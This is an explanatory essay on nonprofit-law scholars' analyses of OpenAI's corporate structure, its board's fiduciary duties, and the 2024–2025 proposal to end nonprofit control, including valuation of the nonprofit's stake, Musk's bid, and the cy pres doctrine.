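# Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz on OpenAI's nonprofit conversion

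## OpenAI's structure and the duties of its nonprofit board: the first analyses, early 2024

Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, specialists in nonprofit law at UCLA School of Law, have written and spoken since January 2024 about the legal position of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"). In 2019 the nonprofit created a business under its control to raise money from investors, and in 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed to end that control. They withdrew the proposal in May 2025 and carried out a different reorganisation that October, which left the nonprofit formally in charge.

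A charity has no shareholders. Its directors hold its assets for the charitable purpose written into its certificate of incorporation, and the law binds them to that purpose even when setting it aside would make many people rich. Chan Loui and Horwitz, with their colleague Ellen Aprill, first examined whether OpenAI's directors could honour that obligation while overseeing a company reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

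Chan Loui practised nonprofit and tax law for decades and is the founding executive director of UCLA's Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. Horwitz, its founding faculty director, was the reporter, or chief drafter, of the American Law Institute's Restatement of the law of charitable nonprofits. The restatement, the first on the subject, took more than ten years, according to UCLA Law's *‘Heroic’ journey* (2023). A restatement collects rules from cases and statutes in one text, which judges find persuasive but need not follow. Aprill is a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles. The three co-wrote "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", published in the journal Tax Notes Federal on 8 January 2024. They published a shorter version, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog on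 5 March.

### The companies beneath the nonprofit

In *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission*, Chan Loui (2024) recounts that by 2019 the nonprofit had raised $130 million of the $1 billion it wanted. Its directors concluded that donations would never pay for the research, so they formed a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, in which employees and early investors could hold stakes alongside the nonprofit.

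In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and share the profits, while a general partner runs the business. Here the general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that the nonprofit wholly owned. It was a "disregarded entity", meaning that it was treated as part of the nonprofit for tax purposes. The nonprofit's board used it to control the companies below. Microsoft invested one level further down, in the operating company, OpenAI LLC. OpenAI GP managed that company too, so the nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure.

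It is unclear whether Microsoft owned part of OpenAI's operating company. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz called it a minority owner, as OpenAI's website once had. In December 2023 OpenAI changed the website to describe Microsoft as having only a profits interest, meaning a right to a share of profits without ownership. Chan Loui, who later put that share at 40%, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in late 2024 that she and her colleagues thought OpenAI had made the change in response to antitrust inquiries. She also thought that newer investors had come in through further subsidiaries about which outsiders knew little.

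Charities have owned businesses for a long time. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2025) discusses Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Rolex, which are all controlled by foundations with charitable missions. As an example, Chan Loui said a charity may run a spaghetti factory, pay tax on the income and spend the rest on its purpose. In most arrangements she had seen, the charity owned all or nearly all of the business, but at OpenAI, outside investment had grown far larger than the nonprofit parent. The business was reportedly worth more than 4,000 times the roughly $19 million in assets that the nonprofit reported for 2022.

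### Five protections

OpenAI's lawyers had anticipated trouble, and Chan Loui credits them with careful work. She identifies five features of the structure meant to protect the nonprofit's purpose, but has doubts about most of them.

The nonprofit had full control of the operating company through OpenAI GP. Investors and employees had accepted this by signing a partnership agreement under which the nonprofit's board governed the partnership in line with its charitable purposes. The operating company's agreement also contained a warning that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors therefore had written notice that the board could put the charitable purposes ahead of returns.

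The directors owed their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit's purpose. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of someone who manages an organisation to act for that organisation and not for themselves or others. In an ordinary company, this roughly means serving the shareholders. OpenAI extended the charitable version of the duty to the partnership beneath the nonprofit. When it announced the partnership in 2019, it wrote that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of its mission.

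A majority of the directors also had to be independent. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Chan Loui objects that OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in it, even if they could profit from it in other ways. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who sued the company in 2024, alleged that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had significant interests in companies that did business with OpenAI. If so, she wrote, Altman had a reason to want OpenAI to be profitable even without owning any of it.

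OpenAI also capped the profits that investors and employees could receive. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion, and anything it earned beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, in which case most of the wealth would go to the nonprofit.

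Chan Loui doubted that such a high cap on investors' returns would limit them in practice. Even Nvidia, one of the most successful stocks of the period, had risen only about thirtyfold in five years. She also knew of no limit on how much new investment OpenAI could accept, and each new dollar raised the amount investors could collect before the nonprofit received anything. A hundredfold return on Microsoft's $10 billion would be $1 trillion.

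Microsoft's multiple may have been lower than the one Chan Loui used, because OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. By late 2024 she had also noticed that new investors were asking OpenAI to remove the cap. This counts against her scepticism, since they would hardly have asked if they had thought the cap was out of reach.

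The last protection concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a largely autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. The directors could therefore exclude investors from what might be the company's most valuable technology by determining that it was AGI.

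The board's power to decide whether AGI has been reached is strong, but experts do not agree on what AGI is, and the academic and policy specialists who might have judged the matter had left the board by the time Chan Loui wrote. Microsoft had good reason to maintain that AGI had not arrived. The nonprofit had the opposite interest, but to act on it, its directors would have had to oppose the partner that supplied much of their money. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI and Microsoft may later have settled on a contractual definition of AGI as a product generating $100 billion in profits. Such a threshold would reduce the board's discretion by replacing a judgement about technology and safety with an accounting test.

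### What the directors owed, and to whom

The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within days he was chief executive again. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, describes how OpenAI then reconfigured the board and how Altman later regained a seat on it. Much of the press treated the episode as a drama about a gifted executive and some directors out of their depth.

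Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the nonprofit and its purpose should have been "the star of the show" in coverage of Altman's dismissal, because every company in the group existed to serve them. They argued that the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes, and owed no comparable duty to Altman, the staff or Microsoft. Most of the directors who voted for the dismissal had no interest in the for-profit companies, and they seemed worried that they could no longer supervise their chief executive or tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purpose. If so, the three wrote, these directors were acting responsibly.

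Nobody had shown that Altman was working against the charity's purpose, and the three authors did not claim that he was. Their narrower argument, which is harder to dispute, is that a board that cannot get reliable information from its chief executive cannot know whether the charity is keeping its promises, and that directors in that position have a duty to act. Whether dismissing him without warning was the best response is a separate question, and the duty leaves directors a good deal of discretion in answering it.

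Delaware case law supports the principle. Legal scholars and former OpenAI employees relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision on the special duty of those who control a charity, in Not for Private Gain's *OpenAI's Proposed Corporate Restructuring* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The three argued that the employees' protest letter would have carried more weight if its signatories had not stood to cash in on a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Chan Loui later added that the nonprofit's early staff had all moved to the for-profit side, so hardly anyone below the board had a reason to speak for the nonprofit. The protest still carries some weight, because some signatories may sincerely have believed that the dismissal would wreck the mission, and a financial interest does not make a belief false. But the near-unanimity that so impressed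 observers is also what one would expect from several hundred people whose savings depended on the outcome.

The article also said a new board could dissolve the charity, as some observers had suggested, or rewrite its charitable purpose to suit the business. Either step would have to follow the bylaws and state law, which typically require notice to regulators, and neither would free the assets from charitable use. Federal tax law requires a Delaware charity's certificate of incorporation to provide that any assets left after it pays its debts go to another charity or to a government for public purposes. Delaware case law is stricter because it treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. The federal rule alone would let OpenAI's assets go to an art museum, but under the Delaware rule they would have to stay with something like artificial intelligence for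 the public benefit. Later in 2024, Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, agreed in *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* that charitable assets and their proceeds stay charitable, although he was more confident that OpenAI could complete a lawful conversion.

Despite these laws, the three were not hopeful. They wrote that even the most carefully designed structure is "for naught" if directors neglect their duties, and that the state and federal officials who might step in had depleted budgets. They said protecting the charitable interests would be "a heroic task", and could only ask that some government authority stay alert. By late 2024 Chan Loui was somewhat more hopeful, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California had both begun asking OpenAI questions.

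### Control on paper and in practice

In June 2023, Altman said, "The board can fire me and I think that's important." Five months later, the board fired him. It had the legal power to do so, and no court reversed the dismissal, but that power proved very hard to use. The company's value depended on its researchers and Microsoft's continued support, and it could lose both. By insisting on its decision, the board risked keeping full control of a company with no staff.

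Commentators disagree about who overpowered the directors. In *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs*, the American legal advocacy group Alliance for Justice emphasizes the staff, arguing that the board acted on its mission but did not foresee how much power employees would have once they threatened to leave. Eldar and Orberg treat OpenAI as a case of investors undermining a mission, and conclude that the law should above all secure a nonprofit's independence from investors. In November 2023 the two pressures were hard to separate, because the employees' stakes were worth what investors would pay for them. If that is right, the profit cap and the board's independence rule did not quite address the problem. They limited what insiders could earn and which directors could vote, but did nothing to stop the people the company depended on from acting together.

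Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, drew a much harsher conclusion. On 9 January 2024, the day after the Tax Notes article appeared, it asked California's attorney general to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution. It later wrote that there was "virtually no evidence", since Altman's return, of the nonprofit putting its mission ahead of the company's commercial aims. The two readings are compatible, since the directors who dismissed Altman may have done their duty and the nonprofit may still have stopped functioning as a charity after most of them left. That is awkward for an argument that rests so much on directors' duties, because it suggests that directors can lose their seats for performing them. The three scholars' answer was to look to regulators, whom employees and investors cannot replace.

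In October 2024, when reports of a restructuring had begun to circulate, Horwitz described the legal standard for joint ventures between a nonprofit and a for-profit. She said that when the two sides conflict, the charitable purpose must always win, and that ensuring this is the job of the board first, and then of the regulators and the court (Beaty, 2024, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*).

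Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's new board, did not dispute the standard. He replied that the board was focused on its fiduciary obligation and that in any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake. But receiving full value does not address Horwitz's point, which was about who prevails when purpose and profit conflict. A nonprofit that has sold its control can no longer make its purpose prevail, however good the price.

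Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer at the firm Venable, told Beaty that regulators reviewing a charity's decision look mainly at how the board reached it, and often defer to the directors' business judgement so long as none of them stands to gain. So even if Horwitz's rule is absolute in principle, regulators may enforce it lightly and focus on whether any director has a conflict of interest. Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed giving equity in the company to Altman, who was by then a director again, but it had not settled on a figure or made a decision. If the board had given him equity, Altman would no longer have been independent even by OpenAI's own definition.

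## What the nonprofit should be paid for giving up control: autumn 2024 to February 2025

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. If OpenAI did not convert into a for-profit company within two years, it would reportedly have to return the money, with 9% interest according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. The investors also wanted OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns. Both changes would take something from the nonprofit, and a charity that gives up assets must receive fair market value for them, the price independent, informed parties would agree on.

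The following month Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024), in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control*, set out what that price should include. They wrote that the nonprofit had a right to the value of its share of the business, payment for giving up control, and something for its claim on future profits, though not to the full $157 billion. Its fair share could make it the wealthiest foundation in the United States, ahead of the Gates Foundation, which had $75.2 billion.

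### Share, control and future profits

The ownership share covers what the business already has, such as ChatGPT. Outsiders did not know how large the nonprofit's share was. OpenAI had told the tax authorities that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities", a term that in tax law depends on economic stakes rather than on who runs the business. Chan Loui told Transformer that this probably meant the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits. Half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation would be $78.5 billion.

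On the 80,000 Hours podcast that November, she said she had heard figures from $37 billion, for the nonprofit's interest in the intellectual property, to about $80 billion, which was simply half the valuation. She added that she was no valuation expert and that investment bankers would have to work it out. The lower figure is close to what OpenAI reportedly meant to pay. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, cites an October report that the nonprofit would get a stake of at least 25%, then worth $37.5 billion, and a January report of only about $30 billion.

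A control premium is the extra amount a buyer pays for a stake because it carries control of the company. Horwitz and colleagues wrote that investment bankers typically put this premium at 20% to 40% of the company's value. Applied to OpenAI's full $157 billion valuation, that would be about $31 billion to $63 billion.

This calculation makes two simplifications. First, buyers normally pay a premium on the shares they acquire, and Chan Loui assumed on the podcast that the percentage applied to the price of a share. If the nonprofit held half the company, the premium would be about $16 billion to $31 billion. Second, the $157 billion was the price of a company that investors expected to leave the nonprofit's control. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* points out that the business must have been worth less while the nonprofit controlled it, and that a fair price should fall between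 the two values. If the business was worth $30 billion under the nonprofit and $100 billion outside it, the nonprofit could accept $40 billion in shares and come out ahead, while the other owners would hold the remaining $60 billion. Nobody could collect that gain without the nonprofit's consent, so its directors had good reason to hold out for more than the minimum.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the buyers had to pay for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require a payment for control separate from the nonprofit's share of the valuation. Horwitz and Chan Loui thought the law required compensation for everything of value the nonprofit lost, including control. Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed it should receive a premium. If so, the practical dispute was about the amount. An activist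 interviewed by Marketplace (2025) treated a 20% premium as the minimum, because the nonprofit clearly had control even though it was unclear how many shares it had.

Horwitz and colleagues thought the claim on future profits might be the hardest part to value, because the nonprofit would receive nothing until investors had reached their profit cap. For the cap, they used the same simplified figure as Chan Loui, $1 trillion on $10 billion invested. They noted that only ten companies had made more than 100 times the amount invested in them over the previous decade.

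The $1 trillion is only a rough guide. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion, and the example leaves out employees and other investors, all of which would raise the threshold, but lower caps for later investors would reduce it. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the financial columnist Matt Levine estimated all the caps together at about $272 billion. If Levine was right, the nonprofit would have started to collect far sooner than the article implied.

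A claim that pays only above a high threshold can still be worth a lot. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for 80,000 Hours, gave an example. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit would get basically nothing. But if it had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $1 trillion on average, because 1% of $100 trillion is $1 trillion. (Subtracting the first trillion for investors barely changes the result.)

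But nobody can measure the 1% chance. If the chance were one in a thousand, the same claim would be worth $100 billion, and at one in ten thousand it would be worth $10 billion. OpenAI had no track record that could show which estimate was right. Buyers would also pay less for profits that might be decades away.

Chan Loui replied that, if she were arguing for the nonprofit, she would say the new investors wanted the cap removed because they expected to exceed it. This is a good bargaining argument because it uses the buyers' behaviour against a low offer. But it can't be used to calculate a figure, and if the new investors had caps well below 100 times, we can infer little from their objection about the chance of reaching $1 trillion.

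The components also overlap. A share in a company is mostly a claim on its future profits, so adding the first component to the third could count the same money twice. Chan Loui was unsure how to treat this, and asked whether the nonprofit owned nothing until investors had received their maximum, or whether it should receive compensation for everything above that point. According to Transformer, even valuation experts could not say whether the right figure was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

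### Cash, shares and votes

OpenAI needed its cash for research, so it was likely to pay mostly in shares of the new company. Wiblin thought the form of payment mattered almost as much as the price. Owners of a private company's shares often cannot sell them for years. The nonprofit might own shares worth tens of billions of dollars and still be unable to make grants when grants could most affect how AI developed. Chan Loui compared this to "waiting for the other person to die" before receiving a bequest.

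She favoured a mix of cash and shares, perhaps with a required cash payment every year. Wiblin suggested a right to sell about 10% of the shares annually. She also wanted some of the shares to carry votes. Even without a majority of the votes, the nonprofit's directors would be "in the room" and could object if the company strayed from the original purpose.

The closest precedents came from health care. In the 1990s many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit businesses, and state regulators required payments to charity in return. When California's Blue Cross insurer converted, $3.2 billion went to set up two health foundations. According to Horwitz and colleagues, critics later pointed out that investors in such companies had made even greater gains soon afterwards. Chan Loui, who credited Horwitz with the expertise on these cases, told 80,000 Hours that a couple of the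 resulting foundations were large but should have received a lot more.

Later gains do not prove that the original price was unfair, since regulators could not have known how well the companies would do, and the new owners may have improved them. Still, the criticism is a reason to take part of the price in shares, because a charity that holds shares benefits if the buyers turn out to have paid too little. But taking shares leaves the charity with less cash, which it also needs. In their Bloomberg Law op-ed of 13 February 2025, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, Chan Loui and Horwitz asked for both an interest in the "enormous value" OpenAI expected to create and enough liquid resources for the nonprofit to operate.

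### Who bargains for the nonprofit

Fair market value assumes arm's-length bargaining, in which each side is independent and looks after its own interests. Altman ran the business that was seeking to leave the nonprofit's control, and he also sat on the nonprofit's board, which had to agree. He reportedly stood to receive equity as well. Chan Loui said on 80,000 Hours that Altman could present his case to the board but could not take part in its discussion or vote. Only directors with no interest in the for-profit business should decide.

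The nonprofit had its own lawyers, she said, and she hoped it had its own valuation experts too, because advisers to OpenAI as a whole would not necessarily put the nonprofit first. Jones, the law professor who thought a lawful conversion was achievable, wrote that the board had engaged such experts. Most of the directors were outsiders with no financial interest in the buyer, so in his view the board mainly had to exclude Altman and anyone else who stood to gain. He cited *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, in which Delaware's Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duties because the process was unfair, even though shareholders sold at a premium. By that standard, even a generous price might not have protected OpenAI's board if Altman had shaped the deal.

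Chan Loui doubted that the directors' lack of a financial interest would be enough. She told Transformer that people commonly saw the new directors as friendly to Altman, and that those who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose had left. The board also had to negotiate under the investors' deadline. Wiblin's description of the refund clause as like "holding hostage the business" overstates the threat a little, because $6.6 billion was about 4% of OpenAI's valuation, and he later thought OpenAI could probably repay it. OpenAI's need to keep raising money was a larger pressure, because investors who disliked the nonprofit's control could refuse to provide more.

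### Musk's offer

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The offer letter, which OpenAI's lawyers filed in court two days later, specified $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's operating assets, with a deadline of 10 May and a final price subject to negotiation (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI*). The offer was about two and a half times the $37.5 billion that OpenAI had reportedly planned to give the nonprofit, and OpenAI had mentioned paying only in shares.

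In *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025), Chan Loui said the bid "sets a floor". The board could pay the nonprofit less, but would have to explain why the nonprofit's assets were not worth that much or why the board's own plan was better. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded the day after the bid, she explained that because OpenAI had announced it would compensate the nonprofit for its stake, the directors had to consider unsolicited offers, though they did not have to accept the highest. They could also ask whether Musk had the money and how his ownership would affect the charitable purpose. Aprill agreed that the board might have to justify a lower price to regulators, and called the bid "an enormous complication" in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025).

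Chan Loui was not sure the floor set by Musk's bid was still high enough, because the Japanese investment firm SoftBank was negotiating to invest at a valuation she put at $260 billion. Musk's bid was 62% of the October valuation but only 37% of SoftBank's.

There were also reasons to doubt that the bid reflected the assets' value. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if the board stopped the conversion, according to Fortune (2025). Chan Loui said most people saw the bid as a tactic to make OpenAI pay more. A bidder who does not expect to win can name a high price at little risk. But the bid was useful to the nonprofit even if it failed, because it gave regulators a specific figure to ask about.

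Altman publicly rejected the offer within hours, and the board soon did the same (*Musk Complicates OpenAI’s Plan*). Horwitz told Goldman that the decision on a sale this large belonged to the nonprofit's board, not to Altman, with the attorneys general and the courts involved. She said nobody could buy the nonprofit itself, but it could sell its assets, as many nonprofit hospitals had done.

The decision whether to sell also had to come before the price. In their Bloomberg Law op-ed, published three days after the bid, Horwitz and Chan Loui argued that OpenAI would first have to show that the law allowed it to abandon its charitable purpose, which they doubted. They argued that a lawful change required fair market value, but that receiving it could not justify the change. Unlike an ordinary company's directors, a charity's directors may not sell just because the price is good. They must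 ask whether selling serves the charity's purpose, and could properly refuse any amount if keeping control served it better.

Musk's offer complicated that comparison because he said the nonprofit would return to its original purpose. OpenAI's plan offered less money and a much broader purpose. Chan Loui wanted to know whom Musk would appoint to the nonprofit's board, because whoever chose most of its directors would control it. She did not conclude that the board should accept the offer.

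### Whether any price is enough

Chan Loui and Horwitz asked that the nonprofit be compensated for giving up control, but Chan Loui did not think money could replace that control. The nonprofit's board could direct the company that was building the technology, while a foundation outside OpenAI could pay for research or criticism. She said on 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit could make sure the work was safe only from its position of control: "It's not a numerical amount. It's a position that is rare." Wiblin added that foundations trying to influence AI had struggled to spend more than a few billion dollars well, so even a very large payment might buy the nonprofit less influence than it already had.

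Encode, an advocacy group that opposed the conversion, went further, telling the court hearing Musk's lawsuit that control over the development of AGI was a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at all, according to Obsolete. A control premium reflects what buyers will pay to run a company for profit. It does not capture the value of control to the nonprofit, which wanted control partly so that it could give up profit when safety required.

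One could reply that control is worth less to a board that cannot use it. After Altman's return in 2023, Bethany McLean, a co-host of Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), called the board "toothless". Chan Loui partly agreed, telling Transformer that the nonprofit might already have lost control and that perhaps the best it could hope for was to "take the money and run".

But the investors acted as if the nonprofit's control had value. They made their money conditional on removing it, and Michael Labriola, a corporate lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing it would significantly increase OpenAI's value to investors. A future board, or one under pressure from an attorney general, might use powers that the current directors did not. Some of the board's weakness was also fixable. Wiblin suggested that the nonprofit could sell 1% of the company, worth about $1.6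 billion at the October valuation, and hire its own staff, although he expected the business and its investors to resist.

By April 2025 Chan Loui was suggesting that the nonprofit could accept less money in return for more power. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast, she proposed giving its board outsized voting rights over safety, even if the nonprofit held only a minority stake, so that the board could stop development it considered dangerous.

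## Whether OpenAI could give up its charitable purpose, and who could stop it: December 2024 to April 2025

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" the business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for ordinary shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

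OpenAI said that investors would supply the capital it needed only in return for conventional shares, and that its existing structure kept the board from giving direct weight to investors' interests. The second reason is weak. In *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general, Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charitable purpose, but could not favour investors at the expense of that purpose.

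The PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, but a PBC's directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, while the nonprofit's directors had to put it first. On 23 April 2025, Chan Loui noted in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that a typical Delaware PBC answers only to its own board on whether it is serving the public. Hedley and colleagues pointed out that shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting profit, but nobody could sue them on the public's behalf for neglecting the mission.

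In their February 2025 Bloomberg Law op-ed, Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote that OpenAI's plan turned the existing structure "on its head". The nonprofit would lose its powers, and the operating company would lose its duty to advance the nonprofit's purposes. They doubted the law allowed this at any price.

### Two versions of the purpose

Their argument depends on what the charitable purpose is, and Chan Loui quoted two versions of it. The original certificate of December 2015, which OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, gives the specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to" artificial intelligence. Chan Loui used this wording on 80,000 Hours in November 2024 and treated it as current. The 2025 op-ed and article quote a different purpose, "to ensure that artificial general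 intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research.

Hedley and colleagues cite an amended version of OpenAI's certificate filed on 23 April 2020, so the wording Chan Loui used in November had been out of date for more than four years. The amendment also weakened the nonprofit's 2015 commitment to seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit when applicable. Since 2020, it has only had to seek to distribute the technology. OpenAI says that it "rephrased" its mission and that the new wording served the same goal.

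Under the 2015 wording, the nonprofit existed to fund AI research. If it had sold its control and spent the proceeds on that research, it could have argued fairly easily that it was still keeping its promise, with far more money. The 2020 wording requires it to try to secure an outcome, with research funding as only one of the means. A nonprofit with no say over any AI developer would find it hard to claim that it was ensuring anything about AGI.

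But neither version mentions controlling a company. The 2020 wording also allows the nonprofit to support related educational, economic and safety policy work. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that OpenAI would have to change the stated purpose to turn the nonprofit into a foundation that only made grants. This was somewhat overstated, because grants for AI safety research fit the existing wording quite well, though grants to hospitals mostly do not.

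The 2015 wording may still apply to some assets. According to Chan Loui's article, the limits on changing a charity's purpose apply to assets already devoted to that purpose. The nonprofit had raised roughly $130 million under the 2015 certificate by 2019, so a court might have to decide which text governs those donations and what OpenAI built with them. The 2015 text would help OpenAI on control but hurt it on open-sourcing.

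### Has the purpose failed?

A charity that wants to use its existing assets for a new purpose typically needs a court's approval. The court applies a doctrine called cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The request fails unless the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court then considers the proposed replacement, which the op-ed says must be as near as possible to the original. Chan Loui's April article puts this a little more loosely, saying the new purposes must "reasonably approximate" the old ones.

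Chan Loui and Horwitz quickly dismissed three of the four grounds. Trying to make AGI benefit humanity is neither illegal nor impossible. A purpose is legally wasteful when the charity has more assets than the purpose needs, but OpenAI was complaining that it had too little money.

That left impracticability, which they called ill-defined and rarely applied. OpenAI could argue that it could not raise enough capital while the nonprofit stayed in charge. They answered that the nonprofit's purpose "is to protect humanity, not to win the race to achieving AGI". Investors' reluctance might stop OpenAI from building AGI first, but the nonprofit had never promised to be first. Under its Charter, OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI, and it commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close before it does. Chan Loui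 added in April that, according to experts who feared uncontrolled development, OpenAI could keep working on AGI more slowly and thoughtfully, and that the nonprofit structure existed for exactly this.

OpenAI has a better answer than the op-ed suggests. The same Charter says that to be effective OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. If that is right, controlling a company that has fallen far behind would not help the nonprofit achieve its purpose, so being unable to raise capital would defeat that purpose after all.

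The dispute is partly about how much OpenAI could raise under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure. Its lawyers sent the response to California's attorney general that May, after OpenAI had dropped the plan. Yet according to Chan Loui, the structure had attracted an estimated $20 billion or more. In spring 2025 OpenAI raised another $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The new round doesn't clearly show that investors would accept the nonprofit's control, because OpenAI might have to return $20 billion of the money if it did not restructure by the end of the year. They may have invested because they expected that control to end. But OpenAI had the burden of showing that its charitable purpose had become impracticable, which would have been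 hard while it was raising tens of billions of dollars.

Chan Loui had been more receptive to the argument in November 2024. She told 80,000 Hours that if investors refused to put in more money unless the nonprofit gave up control, the board could say that the nonprofit could no longer pursue its purpose. She also mentioned the risk that competitors would beat OpenAI "to the finish line". She was partly guessing at what the directors would argue, and she agreed with Wiblin that California's attorney general might ask whether other investors would really refuse.

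Her later scepticism doesn't necessarily mean she changed her mind about the law. In November she was reading the 2015 wording, under which a nonprofit that cannot raise money for research is failing at its purpose. She also assumed that a separated nonprofit would keep making grants for AI research. The December plan instead proposed health care and education projects.

Those projects would have been a problem at the second stage of cy pres even if OpenAI had passed the first. Chan Loui and Horwitz accepted that such work could do a lot of good, but said it had little to do with ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Hedley and colleagues compared OpenAI's plan to a nonprofit founded to make nuclear technology safe selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

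### Purpose or activities

OpenAI's position, as Chan Loui understood it, was that the nonprofit's activities would change but its purpose would not have to. It would stop overseeing a company and start spending its share of the company's profits for the public, and humanity would benefit either way. In March she said that, as she understood it, OpenAI's leaders saw themselves as the good actors in a race that also had bad ones. They believed that giving up the nonprofit's control served the purpose, because they needed capital to win and could not raise it while the nonprofit was in control.

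She called the claim that only activities would change "plausible" for a charity with a general purpose, but argued that this nonprofit had a specific one. Its main activity was overseeing the development of AGI, and if it gave that up, she argued, little of the purpose would remain. She also asked why anyone should trust that OpenAI was the best company to win the race. Wiblin thought a court would struggle to judge whether racing was in the public interest, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the question.

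Because the certificate does not mention control, Chan Loui had to infer the importance of control from how OpenAI had organised itself since 2019 and what it had told the public. There was plenty of this evidence, including Altman's statement to Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission. But a judge might not consider it. According to Hedley and colleagues, Delaware courts consider outside evidence about a certificate only if the text is ambiguous, while California courts consider it if the text could reasonably have the meaning the evidence is meant to prove.

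Jones, the law professor who thought OpenAI could convert lawfully, held that a charity that sells a business only exchanges one charitable asset for another, provided that the process is fair and the proceeds stay charitable. This reasoning suits Chan Loui's spaghetti factory, which matters to the charity only for its income, but it fits OpenAI less well if the business was also how the nonprofit did its charitable work. The 2020 wording supports Chan Loui and Horwitz on that point.

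### Conditions for a lawful separation

In their op-ed, Chan Loui and Horwitz set three conditions under which the nonprofit could stop being OpenAI's parent company and still pursue something close to its present purposes. It would have to receive fair market value, including payment for the control it lost. More than half of its directors would have to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, a stricter test than OpenAI's own, which considered only equity. Its new work should include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

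The last condition separates their proposal from OpenAI's. A well-funded watchdog would still work on whether AGI benefits humanity, but it could no longer order anyone to stop.

The conditions conflict somewhat. Because the op-ed also wanted the nonprofit to share in OpenAI's future gains, the nonprofit would probably own many shares in the main company it was monitoring. A critical report could reduce its own endowment. Independent directors would help, since they would not lose money personally, but they would still have to weigh the value of the shares against the charitable purpose.

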